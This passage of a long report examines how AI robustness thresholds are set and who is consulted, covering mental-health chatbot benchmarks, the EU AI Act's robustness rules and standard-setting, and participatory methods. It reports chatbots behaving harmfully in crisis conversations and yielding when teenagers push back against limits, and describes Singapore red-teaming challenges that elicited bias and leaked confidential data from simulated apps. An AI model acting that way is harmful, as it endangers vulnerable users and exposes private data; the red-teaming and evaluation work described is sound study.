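| MIRROR-Eval | 20 turns | Researchers, using clinical frameworks that six experts reviewed | None reported in setting the criteria |
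| SAFE-Teen | Up to 20 exchanges | Researchers and 12 clinicians | Earlier research in which teenagers named risks |

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the VERA-MH team validated its test on 90 conversations with models from three providers, comparing the ratings of individual clinicians, their consensus and AI judges. Besides the absence of harm, the test measures whether a chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it when necessary and guides the user to human care.

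In K-Bench, many chatbots that responded appropriately to known risk did much less to find out about it. Across 125 versions and settings of 33 models, the average score for clinical judgement was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring risk, which means asking questions that reveal how much danger someone is in, was 79.9, and the lowest score was 22.1.

Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, ran 960 conversations with chatbot products as the public uses them. Companion apps averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, and general chatbots averaged 5.0. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had the lowest averages, at 1.4 and 2.1 respectively, but each behaved harmfully at least once in nearly half of its conversations. A conversation with no harmful behaviour got the top grade even if the chatbot gave no useful support.

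SAFE-Teen is the best test of how chatbots respond to a user who resists. Mock and colleagues copied a conversation at the point where the chatbot offered help or set a limit, then continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. Across 18 chatbots, the failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the chatbot's instructions gave the user's age and told it to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence. Even with those instructions, chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases, and to self-harm in about 75%. Without them, failure rates on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when teenagers pushed back against a limit.

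All four tests stop at around 20 turns. That is long enough for risk to build, but probably too short to reveal much about the weakness OpenAI described, which appears after many messages over a long period. Liao and colleagues chose 20 because most of their trial conversations had settled into a pattern by about the 15th turn. Conversations with a simulated user may settle sooner than those with a person who returns to the same chatbot every night for months.

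The evidence that the simulations are realistic also has a gap where it matters most. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients resembled real users, but they could compare only conversations without risk, because the original studies had excluded people in danger. In SAFE-Teen, clinicians, but no teenagers, judged whether the simulated messages sounded like a teenager's.

### Clinicians or people who have been through it

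People with lived experience did not decide what counted as a good response in any of these tests. OpenAI has also relied mainly on professionals, including more than 170 clinicians for the October 2025 update. It developed a later test, MentalHealthBench, with more than 80 licensed experts, although *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) also has a section on users' perspectives.

One reason to rely on clinicians is to protect participants, since describing a crisis can bring back the distress. Ajmani and colleagues asked for written accounts because writing carries less of this risk than an interview and people can easily stop. They put their follow-up questions to experts instead of participants.

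Clinicians also know that a response that feels helpful may not prevent harm. Earlier research found that calling a helpline reduces immediate risk, although the survey respondents disliked being sent to one. An advocate who runs a support group for obsessive-compulsive disorder warned that reassurance can feed the condition, so a useful answer may leave the user unsatisfied. A psychologist who reviewed *TherapyProbe*'s transcripts compared endless sympathy to "practicing hopelessness". High satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of safety, as it was for blind people who trusted wrong descriptions.

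But clinicians mostly learn from people who come to them and speak openly. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had a therapist but confided her suicidal thoughts only to ChatGPT. Many of the survey respondents also turned to a chatbot to avoid another person's judgement. People like them can best say what would make them keep talking, accept help or close the app.

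Professional judgement doesn't settle every question either, because clinicians sometimes disagree. Clinicians reviewing responses from OpenAI's models agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians rated the severity of suicide risk the same in only 66% of comparisons. Two of the six experts in Liao and colleagues' study rejected the proposed definition of "substituting professional care", an idea that is hard to apply to someone with no access to a professional.

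Still, clinicians can find some of the same problems without a survey. Chacón Sartori defined *EMPATH*'s new measures with practising psychologists, and gives the example of a chatbot that repeats one emergency number to someone who asks for any other option. It would make sense for people with lived experience to propose the situations and say which responses they could use, and for clinicians to rule out the dangerous ones. Researchers would then have to check whether the remaining responses lead people to get help.

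Users' views are also needed on privacy. Ajmani and colleagues want strict limits on storing crisis disclosures, which could affect someone's job or benefits if they got out. But ChatGPT can't connect warning signs across conversations unless OpenAI keeps some record of them. The company says it consulted psychiatrists and psychologists on when to create safety summaries and how long the model should consider them, but it doesn't mention consulting the people the summaries describe.

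### Who receives an alert

Affected people may want opposite things from the same safeguard. A bereaved parent may wish that someone had raised the alarm, while a teenager may say nothing to a chatbot that could tell a parent. Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often hide things from health professionals because they might tell a parent.

False alarms make it harder to decide whether a chatbot should alert parents when a teenager seems at risk. If 0.15% of a million teenage users are at serious risk, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would send 1,350 correct alerts and nearly 10,000 false ones. Some parents would gladly accept about seven false alarms for every real one, but some teenagers would lose the only place where they felt able to talk, and an alert could endanger those with violent parents.

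A well-chosen threshold doesn't help if the alert never arrives. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of this failure a year after OpenAI announced the notifications. The same month, the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT's version for teenagers an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

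Users at risk of suicide can choose a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact, which leaves the decision with them. But Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that someone in crisis may struggle to set it up. A fair test would therefore start with a distressed user who has never opened the settings and end only when the trusted person has received the message.

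## European law and who sets the robustness thresholds

OpenAI can largely decide for itself how reliable its crisis alerts should be. The European Union's AI Act legally requires robustness in the systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable error rates. Standards committees and companies set those later, and the people affected have very little formal role.

High-risk systems include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI used for sensitive decisions, such as those about jobs, university places, credit or public benefits. A model like Amsterdam's would probably count as high-risk, but a voice assistant or an app that describes photographs usually would not.

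### What Article 15 leaves open

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform "consistently" in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Act doesn't define robustness, a new term in EU legislation, or explain what consistent performance means.

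The required level is unclear because a later paragraph of the article requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which sounds stricter than "appropriate". Nolte and colleagues read "as resilient as possible" as the definition of "appropriate". But other articles weaken the requirement. The provider, meaning the company or public body that develops the system, must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, balance robustness against the Act's other requirements, and reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level. The Act does not specify who has to find it acceptable.

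"Consistently" has a similar problem. Researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a score over time, so low variance could count as consistent performance. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time every month, while another alternates between 90% and 96%. By this measure the first system is more consistent, even though the second is more accurate every month.

Providers also choose the measure of accuracy, and a system can look more robust on one measure than on another. For example, suppose software reads 1,000 scans from a hospital's old machine, 100 of which show a tumour. It finds 80 of the tumours and raises 90 false alarms, so it is right about 89% of the scans. On 1,000 similar scans from a new machine, it finds only 50 tumours but raises 60 false alarms, so its accuracy is still 89%. Measured by overall accuracy, the software is perfectly robust to the change of machine,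 although it now misses 50 patients instead of 20. The Act does require providers to document accuracy for the specific groups on whom they intend the system to be used, but documenting an error rate doesn't limit it. This documentation would have exposed the errors for permit applicants with a tremor, provided that somebody had thought of them as a group.

### Accidents and attacks

Engineers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, but Article 15 separates them. Nolte and colleagues explain that the article's robustness paragraph covers unintentional causes, such as a new X-ray machine, and its cybersecurity paragraph covers deliberate ones, such as a doctored image. Natural robustness falls mostly under the robustness paragraph and adversarial robustness mostly under the cybersecurity paragraph.

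An older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, somewhat blurs this division by including unintentional causes among cyberthreats, and a certificate under that law can count towards compliance with Article 15.

Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents, but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the wording is stricter for accidents because providers have more control over faults in their own system than over what an attacker does. If they are right, the stricter duty covers most of what affected people have complained about in the earlier cases, because stuttered speech and blurred photographs are not attacks.

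### From the article to a number

Between Article 15 and a working threshold there are several decisions.

| Step | Who decides | Formal part for affected people |
|---|---|---|
| The article | The European Parliament and national governments | Elections |
| The request for standards | The European Commission | The Commission consults four recognised interest groups |
| The standard | Experts draft it and national standards bodies vote | The four groups can join in, and anyone can comment on a draft |
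| Official recognition of the standard | The Commission | None, though Parliament and governments can object afterwards |
| Tests and thresholds | The provider | None required |
| Conformity assessment | Usually the provider, sometimes an outside body | None required |
| First use | The organisation that uses the system | Sometimes an impact assessment, with optional consultation |

A standard is a voluntary technical document that describes, for example, how to test a product. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider gains a "presumption of conformity" by following a standard that the Commission has checked against the Act and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that the provider's system meets the requirements the standard covers. These are called harmonised standards. Providers have a strong reason to use them, because breaching their obligations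 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Owotogbe and colleagues.

The standard will probably not set a numerical threshold either, because it covers all high-risk AI, and one error rate would hardly suit both tumour detection and university admissions. According to an early description in the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, Germany's standards body, the robustness standard would contain "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to particular uses.

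Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider sets the thresholds. It must define metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose before testing the system against them, which stops it from changing the thresholds after seeing the results.

The conformity assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. For most sensitive decisions, including those about jobs and benefits, the provider does the assessment itself. A biometric system may need an outside assessor if the provider hasn't followed harmonised standards. Medical devices and other regulated products follow the procedure in their own legislation, which often involves an outside assessor. That assessor may reject a badly justified threshold, but has no duty to ask patients about it.

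### A standard that does not exist yet

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025 and later moved the deadline to August 2026, according to slides in the Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025). A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, is responsible for developing them. On 31 July 2026, CEN and CENELEC (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the Act. The standard covers quality management within a provider's organisation.

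Work on robustness is much further behind. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July status list, includes drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight, but none on robustness. The committee had planned to treat accuracy and robustness together, but DIN now lists robustness as a separate part, on which work began only on 4 August 2026. Some related drafts have reached the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment. The cybersecurity draft was submitted in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and Germany's enquiry on risk management ran from 11 September to 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

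The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed providers' duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI for sensitive decisions and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Even so, the robustness standard may be late. The quality standard took roughly nine months from the start of its enquiry to publication. At that pace, a robustness draft would have to be ready for comment by about February 2027 to be published before the first deadline, and the Commission would still have to review it. Without a recognised standard, each provider would have to interpret "appropriate" for itself.

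The hurry also affects participation. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted "exceptional and temporary" measures to speed up the work. The law firm CMS reports that these included fewer stages before publication and a small drafting group for the most delayed texts. It also reports that several committee members warned that the measures could damage consensus. With fewer stages and a smaller group, a volunteer from a charity has fewer chances to see a text and object to it.

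### Civil society in the committee

EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in standard-setting. They can observe any technical committee, send experts to the working groups that draft the texts, and submit formal opinions that national bodies see during voting, but they have no vote themselves (CEN and CENELEC, 2026).

Some of the four have used these rights actively, while the environmental group mostly observes. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission reports that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of the AI committee's working groups. The trade union confederation ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness that it proposed with the small businesses' organisation. Other participants include 5Rights, which campaigns for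 children, and Equinet, a network of equality bodies.

Taking part in standard-setting is expensive and takes time. At a hearing of the European Economic and Social Committee (2026), ETUC's adviser Guido De Jongh said that participation fees keep non-commercial groups out and that standards have historically been "developed by and for businesses". The standards committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 lasted four days, according to an ETUC newsletter (2025). EU grants cover most of the four organisations' costs, but ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on all standards, from AI to machinery. The Commission acknowledges that these organisations still struggle with the length of the process, its cost, and a lack of skills in standardisation.

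Those difficulties affect organisations that have offices in Brussels and a legal right to attend. An association of people who stutter has neither, but it could comment in a public enquiry if it noticed one. During its two-month enquiry on risk management, DIN sold the draft in German and English from €173.40. Some national bodies let people read drafts free online, so the price may not be the main obstacle. It is harder to recognise that a clause about test data will determine whether anyone tests the system on stuttered speech.

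Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, says large technology companies dominate the committee, but the Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right, because that combined group could include few people from civil society, and a headcount is a poor guide to who has time to draft. The Commission doesn't give a response rate for the questionnaire and holds no official statistics on the experts' backgrounds.

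Outsiders can't check either claim, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and agendas and minutes are not public. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Official Journal lists it, so the public's right to read the finished standard doesn't extend to the papers behind it. This may be legally correct, but it keeps the discussion closed while outsiders could still change the text.

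In April 2026, Teresa Anjinho wrote to the Commission that important questions about this secrecy remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). The inquiry has since ended with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The finding clears the Commission of breaching its duties but does not make the minutes public.

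### Standards for particular uses

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that one general standard cannot give providers enough guidance. Like Freiesleben and Grote, Tamponi and colleagues ask what must remain stable in each system ("robustness of what") and under which changes ("robustness to what"). The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For example, a medical system might need to cope with different scanners and radiation doses, while software that processes text has to cope with typing errors.

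They therefore propose several layers. General standards would set shared principles and vocabulary, and standards for each field would identify that field's risks and guide the choice of tests. A public repository would collect good practices and benchmarks, and providers could add new methods and lessons as technology changes.

This would limit the provider's freedom to choose a test that makes its system look good, but it would not in itself give affected people a say. Tamponi and colleagues name only providers as contributors to the repository, and its stated aim is to make assessment less arbitrary and easier to interpret.

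One of their examples shows why it matters who answers the first question. They write that a shop using software to detect shoplifters may tolerate false alerts, depending on its "operational preferences", so long as the software catches most thieves. If a shop has 1,000 visitors a day and ten are thieves, software that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would accuse about 50 honest people a day. The shop might be content with that, but the people wrongly accused would probably want a different standard.

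Still, affected people could influence standards for particular fields much more easily than general ones. Many people who stutter could say what a test of automated job interviews should include, but few could improve a general definition of robustness. The repository could hold their recordings and failure reports alongside the providers' methods, though somebody would have to invite people who stutter to contribute and pay for their time.

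### What auditors think

An audit could also check whether a provider listened to the right people. Owotogbe and colleagues drew their 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 papers. They trace the requirement to involve a range of people, including affected people, to 26 of the papers. Only nine support prioritizing some groups by their knowledge, authority and exposure to failures.

The 128 practitioners who rated the requirements were also less sure about priority, which had the lowest agreement, at 71.88%. This is weak evidence of resistance to affected people, since 92 respondents agreed, 25 were neutral and only 11 disagreed. More people, 14, disagreed with using standardised robustness metrics. The next-lowest requirement, about methods of training models, had 94 in agreement, only two more than priority.

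The neutral answers are also ambiguous, since some respondents may have wanted experts to decide and others may have disliked ranking the groups at all. One respondent warned against overburdening low-risk systems, and another wanted auditors to record how they resolve conflicts between stakeholders.

The study surveyed practitioners, so it can't show what affected people want, and only 143 of the 1,720 practitioners invited replied. It also didn't test whether involving anyone makes an audit better. But it suggests that an auditor who insisted on consulting affected people would meet little open opposition from the profession.

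### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 is the closest the Act comes to requiring consultation. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess how most kinds of high-risk system for sensitive decisions would affect fundamental rights before first using them. Companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must describe who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what happens if things go wrong, including how to complain. The organisation then reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

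The article doesn't require anyone to consult the people it describes. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, suggests involving representatives of affected groups and civil society "where appropriate". Amsterdam went further by taking its algorithm to the Participation Council.

The timing of an assessment also limits what it can change. A city that buys a finished system has to complete the assessment before first use, but by then the supplier has chosen the data, run the tests and probably set the threshold. The city can refuse the system, add human checks or ask for a different setting, but it can't easily ask for a model trained on data about other people. According to Portail Qualité, the standards committee plans a technical report on assessing the impact on fundamental rights, and that report could encourage earlier consultation.

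### Whether thresholds are a matter for experts

The Commission defends industry's large role by saying that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise" and that companies are the main users of the standards.

There are good reasons to leave the thresholds to technical specialists. A threshold can mean something quite different from what it appears to mean, as Amsterdam's did once the model was used on ordinary applications. People without training may ask for an error rate of zero, which no test can establish, or for fewer misses and fewer false alarms from a model that can't deliver both. Badly written tests would protect nobody. An elected Parliament also passed the Act and can still object to a standard.

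But statistical expertise can't establish how bad a wrongful investigation is compared with a missed debt, and every threshold depends on a judgement like that. An engineer can say that one setting of the tumour software would miss 20 patients and raise 90 false alarms, and that another would miss ten and raise 200. Choosing between them means weighing fear and biopsies against late diagnosis, and patients know at least as much about those as the engineer does. The Commission's point about users has a similar weakness, because the users of the standards are companies rather than the people who live with the errors.

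Patients will disagree among themselves, and a committee can't consult everyone about every product, so somebody still has to decide. Experts could run the tests and calculations, then explain the likely consequences of several thresholds in plain terms. Affected people could then say which consequences they would accept, before the provider sets the threshold. The robustness standard is at an early enough stage to require this. Even a smaller rule, requiring providers to record who judged the remaining risk acceptable and whom they asked, would give assessors something to check.

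## Methods of consultation and the objections to them

The method of consultation limits what affected people can say about which errors they would accept. An interviewee can explain that an app fails in poor light, but can't say how often it fails for other people. Testing the app on a set of photographs can measure that failure rate, but it won't show whether anyone wanted the app.

### What each method can add

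| Method | Steps | Main costs | Part of the requirement | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews and surveys | Recruit people, ask about failures, sort the answers | Recruitment, payment, analysis | Behaviour and conditions | People can't report errors they never noticed |
| Co-design workshops | Brief a small group, work through a proposal, revise it, meet again | Participants' time, travel, childcare | Behaviour, conditions, sometimes the threshold | A single session after the main decisions |
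| Advisory panels | Appoint members, brief them, ask for advice before each decision, answer it | Members' and staff time over months or years | The system (including whether to build it) and the threshold | The organisation overrules the advice |
| Datasets made by communities | Agree on uses, collect examples, label them, check the labels | Careful labelling | Conditions, and the correct answer for each example | Others use the data in ways the community didn't agree to |
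| Structured testing | Define a failure, train testers, let them try the system, judge what they find | Training testers and judging results | Conditions that developers missed | Organisers mistake a list of failures for a failure rate |

Interviews are a fairly cheap way to learn about conditions that engineers haven't considered. The University of York's *Validation of safety requirements*, guidance for developers of medical AI, gives the example of a pump that controls drug infusions in intensive care by itself. Clinicians might worry about losing the skills they need when the pump fails, which leads to a requirement for training. An engineer who tested only the pump would miss this concern. The guidance also includes a requirement that the design avoid "alert fatigue", which sets in when staff hear so many alarms that they stop responding. That requirement can't be tested until somebody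 decides how many alarms per shift are too many.

Developers can also use software to gather complaints from app reviews, without talking to anyone. Damian, Ghimire and colleagues (2025), in *REConnect*, warn that such methods under-represent less vocal people, and someone who can't use an app is unlikely to review it. They studied 26 software projects with communities in Nepal and Canada, including a blood donation platform and a tool that helps homeless women find shelter. They concluded that developers need to build trust before they can learn what people need. This is slow, and the projects took between four months and three years. All the projects belonged to a programme at the researchers' own university, so the study can't show whether a few quick interviews would have revealed the same needs.

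In a workshop, people can react to a proposal and change it. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Producing AI*, reviewed earlier projects and found that most consulted people at only one stage, leaving experts to define the problem beforehand and run the system afterwards. They also held four three-hour workshops in Montréal, where one participant said that monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel. Although the study was about citizen participation, its 20 participants were researchers, people from industry and civil-society advocates rather than ordinary residents.

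Members of an advisory panel can question the whole project, as Amsterdam's Participation Council did with Smart Check, but they usually can't stop it. Mushkani and colleagues propose giving communities a veto at set points. A veto would have ended Smart Check a year before its pilot. But it would let a small, unelected group block a system that other people want, so the members would need a good claim to speak for those affected.

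Communities that make their own datasets can help developers test conditions they have no data for. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) describes a project by Nekoto and others in which contributors, including people without formal training, helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. Without such data, a developer can't measure the error rate in a language, let alone limit it.

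### The Singapore challenge

In late 2024, people from across Asia looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of AI models. They used red teaming, in which people deliberately try to expose a system's faults. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that tests AI, organised the exercise.

According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 people came to Singapore in November from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam. Another 308, from seven countries, took part online in December. The 54 were experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology. Japan's six came from universities, a research institute, the country's AI safety institute and an industry association (University of Tokyo, 2024). The experts knew their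 cultures firsthand, but the organisers did not select them for having been harmed by a chatbot.

The in-person challenge had five steps:

1. In two online workshops, the experts gave examples of biases in their countries and voted for the three kinds that concerned them most.
2. The organisers settled on four broad categories of bias, covering gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, and wealth. A fifth was for biases peculiar to one country.
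3. The experts chatted with the models in English and, in a separate exercise, in a language of their own country. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, and gave more points for exposing a bias in fewer messages.
4. They flagged each answer they considered biased and gave a reason.
5. Trained annotators accepted or rejected each flag.

The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. Each country tested three of them, under code names. Besides English, the languages were Chinese, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Thai and Vietnamese, and the online round added Tamil.

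| Exercise | Answers flagged | Flags accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

The last column, which IMDA calls a success rate, measures how often an annotator agreed with a tester. It leaves out all the answers that nobody flagged, so it doesn't show how often the models gave biased answers. IMDA cautiously suggests that safeguards are weaker in regional languages. But IMDA-affiliated staff marked the English answers, while an annotator from each country marked the rest, and those annotators may simply have agreed with the testers more readily.

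Two other findings partly reflect the design of the challenge. Testers needed only one message for 86.1% of the accepted flags, but they also earned the most points that way. Gender bias made up the largest share of accepted flags, at 26.1%, but it also made up 25.8% of all flags, so its share mostly reflects what testers looked for.

The challenge was more useful for finding conditions to test. IMDA started from a list of biases in an American test, and the experts added others. Indian experts added caste, and Vietnamese experts pointed out that prejudice about age in their country tends to fall on the young. But no country's experts put disability or sexual orientation in their top three, and a vote among a few experts can easily leave out a minority's main concern.

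In one case, a tester asked the model to write a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use, and to choose suitable names. It gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. The tester recognised these as local stereotypes, which someone who didn't know Singapore might have missed.

But a single story like this is weak evidence of bias. If a model always used one name from each group and assigned them at random, one story in six would match the stereotypes. A proper test would be to request the story many times and check whether it matched them much more often than that. The people stereotyped might still object to one story in six, and prefer a rule that all three names come from the same group.

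Judging the answers was the hardest part of the project. Annotators had to label each answer harmful or not harmful, and some would have preferred a scale. In one borderline case, a model suggested that a man from the Indian state of Bihar look for a partner in Bihar's cities. The tester saw regional bias, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region. IMDA recommends clearer guidance on such cases and more than one annotator for regional languages.

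IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a second round in January 2026, in which more than 80 experts from 14 countries tried to extract confidential data from simulated apps. This tested adversarial robustness, whereas the first round had asked for everyday messages. The new design allowed a fairer comparison between languages, because testers faced the same seven tasks in English and in their regional language, and IMDA counted every attempt. On average, the apps were more vulnerable to most kinds of attack in regional languages. Identical messages sometimes produced a leak and sometimes didn't, so an app that passes a test once may fail it the next time.

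### From testimony to a requirement

An engineer can't test a complaint until somebody has turned it into a condition, a measure and a limit. Suppose that an applicant in the parking permit example tells the city that her hand shakes, that she filled in the form on her knee, and that her car got towed. The city could proceed as follows:

1. It records the failure and its setting. Staff keep the form, the software's reading of it (a 7 in the number plate became a 1) and her account in her own words.
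2. It separates the condition from the consequence. The tremor and the missing table are conditions, so they belong in the test. The towed car is a consequence, and shows how serious the error is.
3. It chooses a measure. The car got towed because the number plate was wrong, so the city counts permits with a wrong plate among people with a tremor, and ignores misspelt middle names.
4. It agrees on a threshold with applicants. Say 1,000 people with a tremor apply each year. If the software handles every form, 50 of them get a wrong plate. If it passes the 300 least legible forms to a clerk, which takes two more days, five do. If the applicants think 300 delays are a fair price for 45 correct permits, the limit becomes 0.5%.
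5. It tests the software with the same people and with new ones. The first group can say whether the test resembles the situation they complained about. The new people show whether the software works for anyone else, since engineers may have adjusted it to the first group's handwriting. To be 95% confident of an error rate below 0.5%, the city needs about 600 forms without a mistake, and more if each person fills in several.
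6. It reports back on what it changed, what it refused to change, and why.

*Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, 2026) describes RadioVal, an EU-funded project testing software that predicts from MRI scans how a breast cancer will respond to chemotherapy. The team consulted 148 people, including 40 patients and carers, and recorded each requirement's source, author and reason. A colleague could then object that a requirement misrepresented what people had said in a meeting.

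The team wrote 218 requirements and kept 184 after merging or rejecting the others. Of the 158 that came from the consultations and related research, it merged or rejected 33 and marked another 15 as "will not have". One of those 15 came from young patients in Poland, who wanted information about further care or clinical trials. The team thought this valuable but had no budget for it.

Patients had the least influence when the team set priorities. Five experts rated each requirement as "must have" (2 points), "should have" (1), "could have" (0) or "will not have" (−1), and the team averaged the scores. The experts disagreed most about a requirement to prevent racial bias. Three rated it "must have", and two rated it "could have" because the training data lacked information about race. The average was 1.2, which counts as "should have", although no expert had chosen that rating.

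Patients didn't vote because the requirements were in technical language. An expert who had worked on the earlier sessions took part to represent the patients' views, though Dantas concedes that this is not a full substitute. The study also can't show whether the consultation made the software more accurate.

### What companies do

Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with company practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the UN and the OECD, then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommend participation as a way to give affected people more power over decisions. Only 11% of the practitioners named this as a motive. The most common motive, named by 58%, was to understand stakeholders' needs. The interviewees mostly wanted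 this understanding to help them make a product that would sell.

Companies consulted users more than any other outside group, at 58%. While 32% of the practitioners said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% had involved any of those people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners whose systems affected the public were not significantly more likely to consult it, but only about five people in the survey had consulted the public. That is too few to reveal a difference, so the low consultation rates are stronger evidence than this comparison.

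Companies also tend to consult people late. The most common methods were prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%). None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with users or other affected people. By the prototype stage, a complaint is unlikely to change the training data or the decision to use AI.

Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". Kallina and colleagues recruited most of the survey's respondents through a website for paid research participants, so the exact percentages may not hold for the industry. The interviewees volunteered and probably cared about the subject more than most, so practice elsewhere may be worse.

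### People who take part without a formal role

Some people help to shape AI systems without a formal role in the project. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. They argue that participation is meaningful only if people know what they are contributing to, agree to it and can influence the result, and that each condition depends on the one before.

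Many of the people interviewed either didn't know that their work was training AI or couldn't easily withdraw it. A volunteer moderator knew that her online community's posts were training language models, but could withdraw her own work only by leaving the community. A paid moderator had heard at her job interview that the work might be "slightly challenging", then had to watch gruesome videos of the war in her home country. She hadn't realised that her work was also training an AI system. By contrast, a mental health specialist who labels therapy sessions for an AI company can refuse a distressing session and get another.

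Twelve interviews can't show how common either experience is. But people who label or moderate data help determine what a model treats as a correct answer, so they influence its behaviour even if they never see a requirement. They may also be the first to notice a recurring problem. Someone who has labelled the same confusing kind of photograph 50 times has found a condition worth testing, and a developer could learn about it by giving labellers a way to report such cases.

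### Free labour and good publicity

Consultation can benefit the company more than the people it consults. Sloane and co-authors, cited by Elmqvist and colleagues, call this "participation washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and argue that current practice often exploits communities. People contribute knowledge that improves a product, and the company can advertise their involvement whether or not it listened. RadioVal paid none of its participants. The moderators' labour shows how easily work can be mistaken for participation.

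Paying participants addresses part of this objection and isn't expensive. A panel of 12 people who meet six times for three hours would cost €5,400 at €25 an hour. Adding €40 per person per meeting for travel and childcare makes the total about €8,300. Excluding staff time, that is less than 2% of what Amsterdam spent on Smart Check.

A company can pay people to take part in a consultation and still ignore them. It should therefore say beforehand which decisions are open, and afterwards which ones the consultation changed. If no decisions are open, it would be more honest not to hold a consultation.

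### Who turns up

Small groups rarely resemble the population. Damian and colleagues cite earlier work which found that participatory design, as usually practised, is a privileged activity that neglects the difficulties of marginalised communities. RadioVal recruited whoever it could reach and heard from few policymakers or insurers.

How much a group's size and representativeness matter depends on its purpose. One applicant whose car was towed is enough to show that shaky handwriting can cause a serious error. Finding out how common the error is, or whether other applicants would accept her preferred limit, requires a larger and more representative sample.

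Random selection can also miss a small group of users. If 5% of users have a particular difficulty, a random group of 12 has only a 46% chance of including at least one of them. Organisers who already suspect a difficulty do better to look for people who have it, as Apple did with people who stutter. Difficulties that nobody suspects are harder to find, which is one reason to keep a complaints channel open after release.

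### People want different things

Affected people often disagree, and *Which Humans?* lists tension between values among the main challenges of participatory AI. In RadioVal, the younger and older patient groups had considerably different needs and concerns.

Some conflicts disappear once a system offers a choice, such as between a transcript of what the speaker meant to say and a verbatim one. Others remain because one setting has to apply to everybody, as with a police force's match threshold. Without consultation, whoever picks the setting decides such a conflict alone. Consultation can show who would be worse off under each setting, though the decision will still hurt some people.

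The organisers should publish the disagreement along with the decision. For example, RadioVal's "should have" label for the race requirement doesn't show the disagreement behind it.

### Technical knowledge

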